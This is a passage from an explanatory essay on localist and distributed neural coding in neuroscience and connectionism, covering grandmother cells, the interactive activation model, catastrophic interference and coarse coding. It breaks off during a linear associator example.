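# Localist and distributed coding: the debates in neuroscience and connectionism, and what they imply for polysemantic neurons

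## What it means for a unit to represent something

Neural coding is the study of how the electrical activity of nerve cells corresponds to what an animal perceives, remembers or does. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about how much a single cell stands for. On the localist view, some cells each stand for one meaningful thing, such as a particular person or word. On the distributed view, each person or word corresponds to a pattern of activity over many cells, and each of those cells also contributes to the patterns for many other things. Some researchers take an intermediate position, sparse coding, in which only a small fraction of cells is active for any one thing. Others stress that many cells respond to combinations of variables, which is called mixed selectivity.

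The same dispute occurs in connectionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* (2002) describes as a movement in cognitive science that hopes to explain human intellectual abilities using artificial neural networks. The dispute is also relevant to polysemantic neurons, which are artificial neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated properties of the input.

### Units, tuning and readout

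A unit is one element of a network, either a brain cell or an artificial neuron. A brain cell sends out brief electrical impulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. An artificial neuron outputs a number called its activation. It multiplies each input by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero.

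To find out what a cell responds to, experimenters vary one property of a stimulus and record the firing rate at each value. The plot of average rate against value is a tuning curve. Suppose a cell in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area on the main route from the eyes, fires 40 times a second to a vertical bar, 20 times a second when the bar leans by 20 degrees, and hardly at all beyond 50 degrees. Its tuning curve is a hump centred on vertical. Real cells there are selective for several properties at once. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) describes neurons that fire strongly only to a line, edge or grating in a small part of the visual field, and only if its orientation, width and depth fall within fairly narrow ranges.

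The imaginary cell's firing rate doesn't determine the bar's tilt, because the cell can fire 20 spikes a second for a bar leaning left or for one leaning right. A second cell that responds most to a different tilt resolves the ambiguity. This is one reason to treat the activity of a whole layer (the units at one stage of processing) as a single object. The activities of three cells, say (20, 35, 2), form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A localist account claims that the axes themselves are meaningful, while on a distributed account the meaning may lie in points or directions that don't line up with any axis.

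For a pattern to represent an item, the item must at a minimum produce the same or a similar pattern each time. Földiák and Endres (2008) assume this in their definition of a neural code in *Sparse coding*. Most people would add that the rest of the system must be able to use the pattern. Philosophers and neuroscientists are still working on how much more the word "represent" should require, including Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*.

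Discussions of single units often refer to their selectivity and invariance. Selectivity is how narrow a range of inputs a unit responds to. Invariance is how consistently it responds to the same item in different forms, such as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. The two properties vary independently. A unit that fires only to one photograph of a woman is very selective but has no invariance, while a unit that fires to every face from every angle is highly invariant but not selective for individuals.

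Sparseness is a more ambiguous term, because people use it for two different fractions. Population sparseness is the fraction of units active for one stimulus. Lifetime sparseness is the fraction of stimuli to which one unit responds, so it measures selectivity. In both cases a lower fraction means a sparser code. For on-off units the two fractions have the same average, because both averages equal the share of active entries in the table of units against stimuli. But the fractions for a particular stimulus and a particular unit can differ greatly. If 100 units all fire to the same single picture out of 100, each unit is highly selective, responding to 1% of the pictures, yet that picture activates the whole population. Földiák and Endres use perfectly correlated units of this kind to show that selective units do not guarantee a sparse code. The distinction matters because experimenters can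 show many stimuli to one cell much more easily than they can record from all the cells at once, so, as Földiák notes, they know more about breadth of tuning than about population sparseness. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) attributes some of the controversy over which codes count as sparse to this variety of definitions.

Finally, a code can contain information that is hard to extract. Information is explicit when a simple readout can extract it, where "simple" usually means a weighted sum compared with a threshold, roughly what one further neuron can compute. The light-sensitive cells of the retina carry all the information an animal's eyes provide about whose face is in front of it, but no weighted sum of their outputs identifies the face.

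Földiák contrasts a computer keyboard, where one key stands for one letter, with ASCII, the standard code that gives each character its own string of seven bits. Suppose a readout unit has to fire for vowels and stay silent for consonants. With one unit per letter, it can do this with a weight of 1 for each vowel, 0 for everything else, and a threshold of one half. With ASCII, it is impossible. The strings for "a" and "o" are 1100001 and 1101111, and those for "c" and "m" are 1100011 and 1101101. Added position by position, the two vowels give the same totals as the two consonants. So whatever the weights, the scores of "a" and "o" add up to the same number as the scores of "c" and "m", and no threshold can have both vowels above it and both consonants below. The ASCII code contains all the information needed to tell vowels from consonants, but extracting it takes more than one layer of units.

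### Coding objects over 100 units

Take 100 units, each either on or off, and give every object its own pattern. If each object has one active unit, there is room for 100 objects. If each object has exactly five active units, the number of patterns is the number of ways of choosing 5 things from 100:

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520.

If any pattern will do, each unit doubles the number available, which makes 2 to the power of 100, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

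Most of the last code's capacity has no use, so capacity alone does not make it the best code. Földiák and Endres estimate that about 40 on-off neurons have enough patterns to give every moment of a lifetime its own (2 to the power of 40 is about a trillion, and eighty years last about 2.5 billion seconds). The counts also assume that something downstream can distinguish every pattern, that no unit ever misfires, and that objects appear one at a time.

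If all 2^100 patterns are in use, noise that switches any single unit on or off turns one object's pattern into another's, and the error can't be detected from the pattern. The five-unit code has a milder version of this problem, because many of its 75 million patterns share four of their five units. The remedy is to leave most patterns unused. If no two objects may share more than two active units, each set of three units can belong to only one object. There are 161,700 such sets and each object uses ten, so the code can hold at most 16,170 objects. That is a tiny fraction of 75 million but still far more than the 100 objects a one-unit code can hold, and a pattern with two mistaken units is still closer to the right object's pattern than to any other. A one-unit code can be protected more crudely, by duplicating each unit. By Földiák's figures, two copies of a unit that works 99% of the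 time give 99.99% reliability if they fail independently. With 100 units, this would halve the number of objects to 50.

A code can also become ambiguous when several objects are present at once. With one unit per object, two objects turn on two units, and there is no ambiguity. With five units per object, two objects that share no units turn on ten, and ten units contain 252 different sets of five. If every pattern is in use, 250 of these sets belong to objects that are not there, which Földiák calls "ghost" items. The rule against sharing more than two units also removes these ghosts, because any five of the ten units must include at least three from one of the real objects, and the rule forbids a third object from having those three. With three real objects, ghosts can occur again. In a dense code, where about half the units are active for each object, two unrelated patterns together turn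 on about three quarters of the units, and if all patterns are in use, that combination is the pattern of some third object. Földiák accordingly rates local codes as able to represent an unlimited number of items at once, sparse codes several, and dense codes one.

The one-unit code also has a disadvantage, which is that anything a system learns about one object stays with that object's unit and does not carry over to similar objects. If similar objects are represented by overlapping patterns instead, some of that learning carries over automatically.

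The counts also don't show what the units mean, which Földiák considers a much more significant question than sparseness. A code could assign the five-unit patterns to objects at random, or it could have each unit stand for some property, so that a tiger's pattern consists of the units for its properties. The two codes could be equally sparse, but a random pattern only identifies the object. When units stand for properties, similar objects have similar patterns, the shared units show how the objects are similar, and an unfamiliar object gets a sensible pattern the first time it appears.

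Property units have their own difficulty with several objects, though. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the example of a yellow triangle and a blue circle shown together, which turn on the units for yellow, blue, triangle and circle. A blue triangle and a yellow circle would turn on the same four. Theorists call this kind of problem the superposition catastrophe, in which the patterns for several items are active in the same units at once and nothing marks which parts belong together.

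### From the pontifical cell to the connectionists

The idea that one cell might stand for something complex predates recordings from single neurons. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the extreme version to William James, who in 1890 imagined a central or "pontifical" cell to which consciousness was attached and on which all other cells acted. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells.

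In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made the first detailed scientific proposal that single cells, which he called gnostic units, respond to faces, hands, emotional expressions or places. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific shapes, and that their responses depend less on where the shape appears. Konorski supposed that this progression continues until it reaches gnostic units. He also supposed that units of the same kind are grouped together in a "gnostic field". This would explain why some patients with brain damage can no longer recognise one category of thing, such as faces, and why damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain, impairs visual recognition in monkeys.

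The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT. In it, a fictional Russian neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she is displayed. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy can no longer remember his mother, though he still understands what a mother is. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross dates the story to 1967 in one place and about 1969 in another. The later date is likelier because Roth published the novel in 1969.

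People often overlook that the surgeon in the story removes thousands of cells, so the original grandmother cell was never a single irreplaceable neuron. They also overlook that the story is inconsistent about what the cells stand for, since the cells respond to *a* mother but Portnoy loses the idea of *his* mother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, finds the same inconsistency in the later scientific literature, where writers did not always separate a cell for one's own grandmother from a cell for grandmothers in general. She also objects to treating grandmother cells and gnostic units as the same idea, whereas Gross calls them virtually identical. Her objection seems right as far as evidence goes, because an experiment that ruled out cells for individual grandmothers would not rule out cells for faces or hands. Horace Barlow, who rejected the single grandmother cell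 in 1972, proposed that a small number of "cardinal" cells stand for each percept.

In the 1980s the argument moved to computer models. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described the traditional proposals as two extremes, one neuron per concept and a fully distributed, "holographic" alternative. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the connectionists' standard definitions. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity, while a distributed one uses a pattern of activity over many elements, each of which helps to represent many entities. They thought distributed representation was compatible with the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs, since they expected distributed patterns inside specialised modules. They also admitted that the two schemes can be hard to distinguish. If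 activity spreads from a concept's own unit to the units of related concepts, many units are active under either scheme, and the main remaining difference is that the localist network has a particular unit that serves as a handle for the concept.

### What "distributed" means

Feldman later complained that people applied the word "distributed" to so many different schemes that "the term has lost its usefulness". The philosopher Tim van Gelder took up this complaint in *What is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991) and distinguished several meanings of the word.

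In the weakest sense of "distributed", an item is represented across several units. Van Gelder calls such a representation "extended". Extension is attractive because it can protect against damage. Keeping several copies can be enough, as it was for medieval manuscripts, but using more units does not guarantee protection. For example, storing a number N on a computer as a string of N bits takes far more resources than ordinary binary and is no more reliable.

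A stronger definition also requires each unit to help represent several items. This requirement is the second half of Hinton and colleagues' definition, and van Gelder objects that a pocket calculator meets it. The calculator stores each number as a pattern of bits, and every bit helps store many different numbers over the course of a calculation, yet nobody thinks a calculator has distributed representations in any interesting sense.

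Van Gelder's own answer is superposition, in which several contents share the same resources at the same time. *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder's dissertation, describes a single state that represents many contents at once. That excludes the calculator, whose register holds one number at a time. The clearest case is a network's weights. A network of the kind that Hinton and colleagues describe stores a new item by changing a great many weights very slightly, and every weight carries traces of many items. An inactive memory is not stored as a separate pattern, but the network can re-create it from the weights. By contrast, a network with one unit per item at both input and output can give each association its own connection.

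Superposition comes in degrees, as van Gelder accepted, and it may not distinguish connectionist models from symbolic ones as clearly as he hoped. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* points out that older, symbolic models often describe concepts as sets of shared features, so one feature helps represent many concepts in those models too.

A code can be distributed in one sense but not in another, so an argument for one sense may not support another. Lettvin's 18,000 mother cells are distributed in the weakest sense, since many units stand for one item, but the code is still localist because each cell stands for that item alone. If a patient loses thousands of neurons and can still recognise everyone, that counts against a code with one irreplaceable cell per person, but not against a code with many identical cells per person.

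## The case for one unit per meaningful item

Few localists have defended a code with one irreplaceable cell per person. The most influential version of their position came from Horace Barlow, a British vision researcher, who set out five "dogmas" about cells and perception in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). In a passage that Feldman quotes, Barlow admits that they are "dogmatic and incautious", because he wanted them to be clear and testable. In outline:

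1. To explain how the nervous system works, it is enough to describe the signals that nerve cells send each other and how they respond to them. Nothing else "looks at" this activity.
2. Fewer cells are active at later stages of a sensory pathway. The system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active cells as possible.
3. Each cell has a trigger feature, the stimulus that makes it fire. Genes and experience match these features to regularities in what the senses receive.
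4. Activity in high-level cells directly causes the elements of perception.
5. A cell's firing rate corresponds to the degree of certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow's fourth dogma is the localist one. He thought that a percept corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level cells, each with a trigger feature about as complex as the meaning of a word. He called these cardinal cells, in contrast to James's pontifical cell. Several are active at once, like the words in a sentence, so a modest number of cells can describe a huge number of scenes. Barlow's code is therefore localist for the elements of a scene, but it represents the whole scene as a pattern over several cells.

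Feldman thought the dogmas were less controversial than the caricatures of them, but he wanted to revise the fifth because a firing rate carries information about the stimulus as well as about certainty. A cell that responds most strongly to vertical bars may fire at half its maximum rate because the bar is tilted, even if the bar is perfectly visible.

### Networks with a unit for each concept

Barlow's doctrine was about real neurons. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard used similar units to build models of thought. They wanted a model of the mind other than the serial computer, which carries out one instruction after another. McClelland (1988) traces the term "connectionist models" to this paper and an earlier one by Feldman.

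Feldman later explained why with a calculation. People do many simple tasks in a few hundred milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to respond. The brain therefore has time for about 100 successive steps, far too few for an ordinary program that looks up stored facts and interprets them. He concluded that knowledge must be built quite directly into the connections.

One of his examples, adapted from the computer scientist Lokendra Shastri, has units for "ham", "salty", "pink", "has taste" and "has colour". An intermediate unit links "ham", "has taste" and "salty", and becomes active when any two of them are. Activating "ham" and "has taste" therefore turns on the intermediate unit and then "salty", which gives the taste of ham. The same network can also work backwards and identify a salty, pink food as ham. Anyone who knows the labels can follow each step, which is much of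 the appeal of localist models.

### How the interactive activation model recognises a word

The best-known localist model, from *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981), was built to explain a puzzle about reading. In 1969 the psychologist Gerald Reicher briefly showed people a word, a meaningless string of letters or a single letter, then asked which of two letters had appeared at a given position. People did best with words, even though they could not have guessed the answer from the other letters, since both options made a word.

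The model has three levels of units. The lowest detects features, such as a diagonal stroke at the lower right. The next has a unit for each letter in each of four positions, and the highest has one for each of 1,179 four-letter words. Units that support each other have excitatory connections, so the unit for an initial T excites the unit for "this" and receives excitation back from it. Inhibitory connections link units that contradict each other, including all the word units, because only one word can be in a given place.

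At each time step, a unit adds up its excitation and subtracts its inhibition. Each influence is the activation of a neighbouring unit multiplied by the weight of the connection, and units at or below zero have no influence. If the result is the net input n, the unit's current activation is a and its resting level is r, then

new a = a − 0.07 × (a − r) + n × (1 − a) when n is positive,

new a = a − 0.07 × (a − r) + n × (a + 0.2) when n is negative.

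The middle term pulls the unit's activation back towards its resting level, and the last term pushes it up or down. The push shrinks as the activation approaches its maximum of 1 or its minimum of −0.2.

Suppose the display is WORK and its four letter units are each active at 0.5. The weight from a letter to a word that contains it is 0.07, and the weight from a letter to a word that lacks it in that position is −0.04. Before the words start to compete, their net inputs are as follows:

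| Word unit | Letters shared with WORK | Net input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| work | 4 | 0.140 |
| word | 3 | 0.085 |
| weak | 2 | 0.030 |
| wear | 1 | −0.025 |
| gill | 0 | −0.080 |

So the unit for "word" initially gets more than half as much input as the unit for "work". The word units then inhibit each other with a weight of 0.21. Suppose, for simplicity, that "work" and "word" are the only two words, both rest at zero, and the letters stay at 0.5. After one step, "work" is at 0.14 and "word" is at 0.085. "Word" keeps rising for three more steps, to about 0.16, and then falls as "work" inhibits it more strongly. "Work" settles at about 0.67 and "word" at about −0.09.

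The unit for "word" is thus briefly active when the display is WORK, but it still stands for "word" alone. It gets its greatest input from the display WORD, and whenever it is active it supports the letters W, O, R and D. Its activity during the display of WORK represents a hypothesis that other evidence soon rules out.

The feedback from words to letters explains Reicher's result. McClelland and Rumelhart ran the full model on a display whose last letter could be either K or R. "Work" was the only word that fitted, so its unit rose to an activation of about 0.8 and strengthened K over R. In a simulation of a bright display followed by a distracting pattern, the model identified 81% of letters in words and 66% of letters surrounded by number signs, close to the 80% and 65% that people had scored. The fit was worse for dim displays, where words had a 10-point advantage in the model but only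 a 5-point advantage in people. McClelland later conceded that the model also failed to explain some data that earlier models had explained easily.

The model's word units also help it identify letters in pronounceable non-words, which have no units of their own. MAVE at first activates 16 word units, most of them for words that share three of its letters, such as "have" and "gave", and together these units strengthen the letters M, A, V and E. At the word level, MAVE therefore corresponds to a pattern over many units, each of which stands for a different word. McClelland and Rumelhart did not claim that their units correspond to individual neurons, so the model's success is evidence about how reading works rather than about what single cells do.

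### Page's manifesto

During the late 1980s and the 1990s, most modellers moved from networks of this kind to networks trained with backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error at the output. A network trained this way to map the sounds of words to their meanings does not usually develop an intermediate unit for each word, and many modellers concluded that such units were unnecessary. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto*, Page (2000) argued that these modellers had underestimated networks with such units.

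Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Page calls a model localist if it contains localist representations, even if it also contains distributed ones. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) keeps this definition almost unchanged. It defines a model as localist for a type of entity, such as words, if every familiar example has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. A unit may be a cell or a group of cells. By this definition, the interactive activation model is localist for words, even though a word also corresponds to a pattern over four letter units.

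"Responds maximally" can mean that the unit responds more to this item than to any other item, or that it responds more to this item than any other unit does. Page uses both versions, and both hold in his simulations. Neither is very hard to satisfy by itself. Every unit has some item to which it responds most, so in a large distributed network each familiar word might, by accident, be the top item for some unit. To rule out such accidents, Page also requires that the unit's maximal activity signal the item's presence in a way the task uses.

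Page's generalised model learns by competition. Each unit in the upper layer compares the input with its own weights, and the unit with the closest match suppresses the others. Only that unit then moves its weights towards the input. If no unit matches well, the network can assign the input to an unused unit, which can learn it in one presentation while the units for old items keep their weights. A unit's weights can store a single example or the average of several. Page (2000) therefore says in *Sticking to the manifesto* that localist networks implement both exemplar models, which classify things by their similarity to remembered cases, and prototype models, which compare them with a typical case.

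Localists also claim that their models are easier to interpret. The psychologist Christopher Green had complained that the units and connections of a network do not correspond to anything in the way that the variables of older models did. Goldsmith (1998) replied that localist models are an exception, because their elements map fairly transparently onto claims about the mind. This is true of Shastri's ham network, but partly because its designer chose the labels.

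Several published commentaries on the manifesto raised this and similar objections. Leth-Steensen (2000), in *Localist network modelling in psychology*, objected that complex behaviour requires intricate hand-designed networks. Competitive learning partly answers this because it produces the units without a designer, but someone still has to choose the layers and what they represent. Beaman (2000), in *Neurons amongst the symbols?*, thought Page had missed a larger question about which level of explanation suits a given psychological problem. *An extended local connectionist manifesto* (2000) was more sympathetic but criticised the model as too restrictive because it did not cover events, situations, actions and plans. Page replied that no commentator had questioned the viability of the localist approach. That seems fair, but viability is a lower standard than the manifesto's conclusion that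 psychologists should prefer localist models.

### Can recordings rule out localist units?

Critics also had evidence from brains. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) analysed recordings from 14 face-responsive neurons in the temporal cortex of macaque monkeys. The information about which face was shown grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons, so the number of faces distinguishable from their responses grew exponentially. The researchers concluded that the code was "truly distributed", because with one cell per face the number of distinguishable faces would grow only in proportion to the number of cells.

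Page tested this reasoning on a network he knew to be localist. He gave each of 110 pictures of faces, described by 50 numbers apiece, its own unit, which received more input the closer the current picture was to its own. After adding some noise, he checked that the network still identified every picture correctly. He then sampled up to 14 units at a time, always leaving out the unit for the face on display. Each added unit contributed between 0.23 and 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits per neuron in the monkeys. By the logic of the original analysis, 100 of these units could represent at least 150 million faces.

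This is because localist units respond in a graded way. Page's example is a cell for his great-aunt, who looked like his grandmother. The cell would respond quite strongly to a picture of his grandmother and weakly to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks, so it helps to tell those two apart although it stands for neither. His network was also not sparse. It averaged 0.85 on a measure for which some researchers treat values above 0.60 as a sign of a very distributed code.

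This undermines the inference from the monkey data to a distributed code, but it doesn't support a localist one. Page accepts that recordings could rule out localist units only if researchers sampled a large proportion of the relevant cells with a large proportion of the relevant stimuli. A position so hard to refute with recordings needs other support, though the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that recordings do provide some. Page's preferred positive evidence comes from Sakai, Naya and Miyashita (1994), who trained monkeys to associate pairs of patterns. Some cells responded most to the patterns of a learned pair, and less as the experimenters altered the patterns. We would expect this if learning had centred the cells' tuning on those patterns, though a cell that responds to both members of a pair represents the pair, if it represents any one thing.

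### Cell death, numbers and generalisation

A common objection is that neurons die, and people do not lose a concept each time. Feldman puts the loss at about 100,000 a day out of 100 billion, or about 3% over eighty years. A person with 100,000 concepts and one cell for each would lose about 2,900 concepts. With three cells for each, scattered so that they die independently, the person would lose two or three concepts, and with five cells for each, probably none. Feldman estimates the risk of losing two copies of a concept at one in ten million, which is far too low on these figures, but a few more copies still answer the objection. Page's definition allows for extra copies because it requires "at least one" unit.

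A harder objection to answer is that the brain has too few neurons to give every combination of properties its own unit. Feldman considers six properties that the visual system detects at each point: orientation, intensity, hue, depth, direction of motion and size. With ten values of each, one unit per combination requires a million units for each point. Covering about a million points would therefore take a trillion units, ten times his estimate of the number of neurons in the whole brain. Memories raise the same problem, since nobody could have a separate cell for every combination of their grandmother's age, outfit and position.

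Feldman therefore rejects the pure one-unit code and prefers one in which a few units together represent each concept. Page's definition avoids the problem differently, by requiring units only for familiar items of a chosen type. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of words needs very few neurons, and the definition doesn't require a unit for every sentence. But then something other than single units must represent sentences. The linguist Jeffrey Elman, who worked on networks that process grammar, listed the rule of "one node/one concept" among the localist approach's drawbacks in 1991. Barlow proposed that several word-like cells be active together, but this leads to the superposition catastrophe, because the cells for "dog", "man" and "bite" would all be active whichever of the two did the biting. This is the gap behind the call to include events and actions in the sympathetic commentary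 on Page.

Localist models can also generalise, despite their reputation for doing so poorly, as long as more than one unit can be active at a time. With graded responses, a new face partly activates the units for similar faces, so whatever the system has connected to those units carries over to the new face, just as MAVE benefits from "have" and "gave". Page also reports a localist network that pooled many examples of happy faces, learned which of the 50 dimensions mattered, and could then recognise happiness in faces it had not seen before. But this depends on an input layer that already gives similar faces similar patterns, so a localist model may need a distributed code beneath its localist units to generalise.

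### Catastrophic interference

Localists object that networks with distributed representations can lose what they have learned when they are trained on something new. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used backpropagation to train a network first on sums that involve adding one, and then on sums that involve adding two. As the network learned the second set, it rapidly forgot the first. People forget too, but practising adding two does not make them forget how to add one.

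A network with two weights can show the mechanism. Its output is the sum of its two inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and both weights start at zero. Training the network to output 1 for the pattern (1, 1) moves both weights to 0.5. Training it next to output 0 for (1, 0) reduces the first weight to zero, because only that weight affects the output for this pattern. The network now outputs 0.5 for (1, 1), half of what it had learned to output.

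The network can store both facts exactly, with weights of 0 and 1. If training alternates between the two patterns, the weights approach those values, and each further pair of corrections halves the remaining error on (1, 1). The loss comes from learning one fact and then the other with shared weights. A localist network can avoid it by giving each pattern its own unit and weights.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that this problem explains why the brain has two memory systems. In their theory, called complementary learning systems, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need for remembering events, stores new experiences quickly. It then reinstates them over a long period, mixed with older material, so that the cortex can adjust its shared weights gradually without losing what it has already learned. The cortex has to learn slowly, according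 to the theory, to extract the structure that many experiences have in common.

Page objects that the theory already gives up fully distributed coding in the hippocampus, since fully distributed networks cannot learn in one trial. He also thinks people misuse the theory as evidence that learning in the cortex is distributed. A fast-learning hippocampus would make distributed learning in the cortex possible, but a localist cortex would also benefit from averaging slowly over many episodes.

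Page's main criticism is that the cortex cannot rehearse its old memories. To rehearse an old face-name pair, backpropagation needs the correct name to compare with the network's current output. The hippocampus can supply the names for new faces, but the old names are stored only in the cortex, which "cannot mark its own homework". Robert French proposed a way round this in 1997. Before new learning begins, the system feeds random inputs to the cortical network and records the outputs, then mixes these pairs with the new ones. Once new learning changes the weights, the network's outputs differ from the recorded ones, which gives backpropagation an error to correct, so Page's objection does not rule out rehearsal in principle. He is more convincing when he argues that random samples will protect arbitrary pairings poorly, since a person's name cannot be worked out from the names of people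 who look similar.

The theory also faces evidence that the cortex can sometimes learn quickly. Rats that knew an arena well rapidly learned new links between odours and places, apparently in the cortex. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) discuss this result in a review of the theory, and suggest that the cortex learns quickly when new information is consistent with what it already holds. Page replies that a link between an arbitrary odour and a place is new information, and that learned units for the places would explain the speed more simply.

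The human evidence is mixed. Merhav, Karni and Gilboa (2014) studied a few patients with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. The patients learned names for unfamiliar pictures in as few as three trials and still knew them the next day. But if they learned a second name for the same picture five minutes after the first, they remembered neither. Page grants that the theory would predict roughly this kind of fragile learning in a cortex that has to learn fast, but he points out that in a distributed network the second name should mostly have replaced the first.

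## The case for patterns over many units: coarse coding and shared weights

Storing many things in the same weights causes interference. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued that it also brings considerable benefits, first in a 1984 technical report and then in the 1986 chapter that he and colleagues developed from it. The chapter's most surprising result is that a group of units can represent things more accurately when each unit is less specific. Its other arguments concern generalisation, damage and the learning of new concepts. Hinton and colleagues granted that some localist models, including the interactive activation model, share several of the advantages they described.

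### How broadly tuned units give precise positions

Suppose a group of on-off units represents the position of a dot on a surface. Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by moving the dot a standard distance in a straight line and counting the different patterns of active units it produces.

The scheme that needs the fewest units uses some for horizontal position and others for vertical position, but it fails with two dots because of the superposition catastrophe. A localist scheme avoids this by dividing the surface into small squares with one unit each. Its accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units, so 100 units make a ten-by-ten grid. In k dimensions, accuracy grows with the kth root.

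Coarse coding gives each unit a large circular zone instead, and lets the zones overlap. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. A straight path enters every zone whose centre lies within one radius r of the path, and it crosses the edge of each of these zones twice. Their centres lie in a strip of width 2r, so the number of crossings is proportional to r and to the number of units n. In three dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder, whose cross-section is proportional to r squared, and in k dimensions the cross-section is proportional to r to the power k−1. Therefore

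accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1).

For example, 100 units might have zones of radius r metres, centred at random points on a surface one metre square. If we ignore the borders, a path one metre long enters 200r zones and leaves as many, so the pattern changes 400r times.

| 100 units arranged as | Units active for one dot (average) | Changes per metre | Average distance between changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
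| A grid of 10 cm squares | 1 | 10 | 10 cm |
| Zones of radius 10 cm | 3.1 | 40 | 2.5 cm |
| Zones of radius 20 cm | 12.6 | 80 | 1.25 cm |

The wide zones do better because an on-off unit carries the most information when it is on half the time. Each unit in the grid is on for 1% of positions and carries 0.08 bits on average, whereas a unit with a 20 cm zone is on for about 12.6% of positions and carries 0.55 bits. The gain from widening the zones increases with the number of dimensions. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 2^5, or 32.

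Hinton and colleagues thought coarse coding might explain why many cells in visual cortex respond to a feature anywhere in a fairly large region. These large regions may help to pinpoint where the feature is, though researchers often see them instead as a first step towards recognising a shape wherever it appears.

The same idea works for discrete items, such as words or symbols, if each unit stands for a set of items and the active units together identify the one item that belongs to all their sets. *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties* analyses memories of this kind, in which a symbol counts as present when every unit in its pattern is on. They can hold several symbols at once, possibly with fewer units than a conventional scheme, but storing too many produces "ghost" symbols that were never stored.

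### Where width stops helping

In one dimension the exponent k−1 is zero, so width makes no difference. For example, a hundred overlapping intervals on a line have two hundred ends, however long the intervals are.

Wide zones can locate a lone dot very accurately, but they blur dots that are close together. Suppose two dots lie 10 cm apart under the 20 cm zones in the table. Almost every zone that contains the point halfway between them also contains at least one of the dots, so adding a third dot there leaves the pattern unchanged about 97% of the time. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a zone's diameter should be about equal to the spacing between the things present at once.

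A third limit is that nearby positions turn on similar sets of units, so they have similar effects on whatever those units connect to. This suits a task like reaching, where the right movement for one position is close to the average of the right movements for its neighbours, but not a task in which neighbouring positions need unrelated responses.

The derivation also leaves out noise. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning: To Sharpen or Broaden?*, analysed noisy units with smooth tuning curves. They measured precision by Fisher information, which describes how tightly a noisy response constrains a variable. The smallest change in the variable that an ideal observer can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the Fisher information.

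A unit's Fisher information depends on the square of the slope of its tuning curve, because a steep curve turns a small change in the stimulus into a large change in firing. Doubling the width of every curve halves the slopes, so each responding unit contributes a quarter as much information. But in D dimensions, each stimulus also falls within the range of 2^D times as many units. The total information is therefore proportional to σ^(D−2), where σ is the width. Doubling the width halves the information in one dimension, makes no difference in two, and doubles it in three.

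The exponents differ by one because Hinton's zones have sharp edges at any size, whereas smooth tuning curves get flatter as they widen. If noisy units had edges of a fixed steepness, the number of units with an edge near the stimulus would grow as r^(D−1), and the Fisher information would grow at the same rate, matching Hinton's exponent. When the edges stretch with the zone, the number of units with a sloping part near the stimulus grows as r^D, but the information from each falls as 1/r², so the total grows as r^(D−2).

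The two quantities are also on different scales, since Fisher information corresponds to the square of accuracy. In six dimensions, doubling the width multiplies Fisher information by 16, so the smallest detectable change shrinks by a factor of four, much less than Hinton's factor of 32.

Even this depends on how the noise in different units is correlated. For that reason, Pouget and colleagues (1999) concluded in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* that nobody can tell in general whether narrow or wide curves are better. The range of possible stimuli also matters. When Brown and Bäcker (2006) limited that range in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, narrow tuning was better in one and two dimensions, and there was a best width in three or more. So broad tuning in a recorded cell does not by itself show that the code is efficient.

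### Two memories in one set of weights

A coarse code shares units between items, and a network can also share weights between them. The simplest network that does so is the linear associator, for which *Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (1988) cites work by Steinbuch in 1961, Anderson in 1970 and Kohonen in 1972. Every input unit connects to every output unit, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. To store a pair of patterns, the network multiplies the activities at the two ends of each connection, divides the product here by the number of input units, and adds the result to the weight. The table of these products is called an outer product. To store a second pair, the network adds that pair's table to the first.

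Take four input units and two output units, with 1 for active and −1 for inactive. Pair A links the input (1, 1, −1, −1) to the output (1, −1), and pair B links (1, −1, 1, −1) to (1, 1). The summed weights are:

- into the first output unit: 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5
- into the second output unit: 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0

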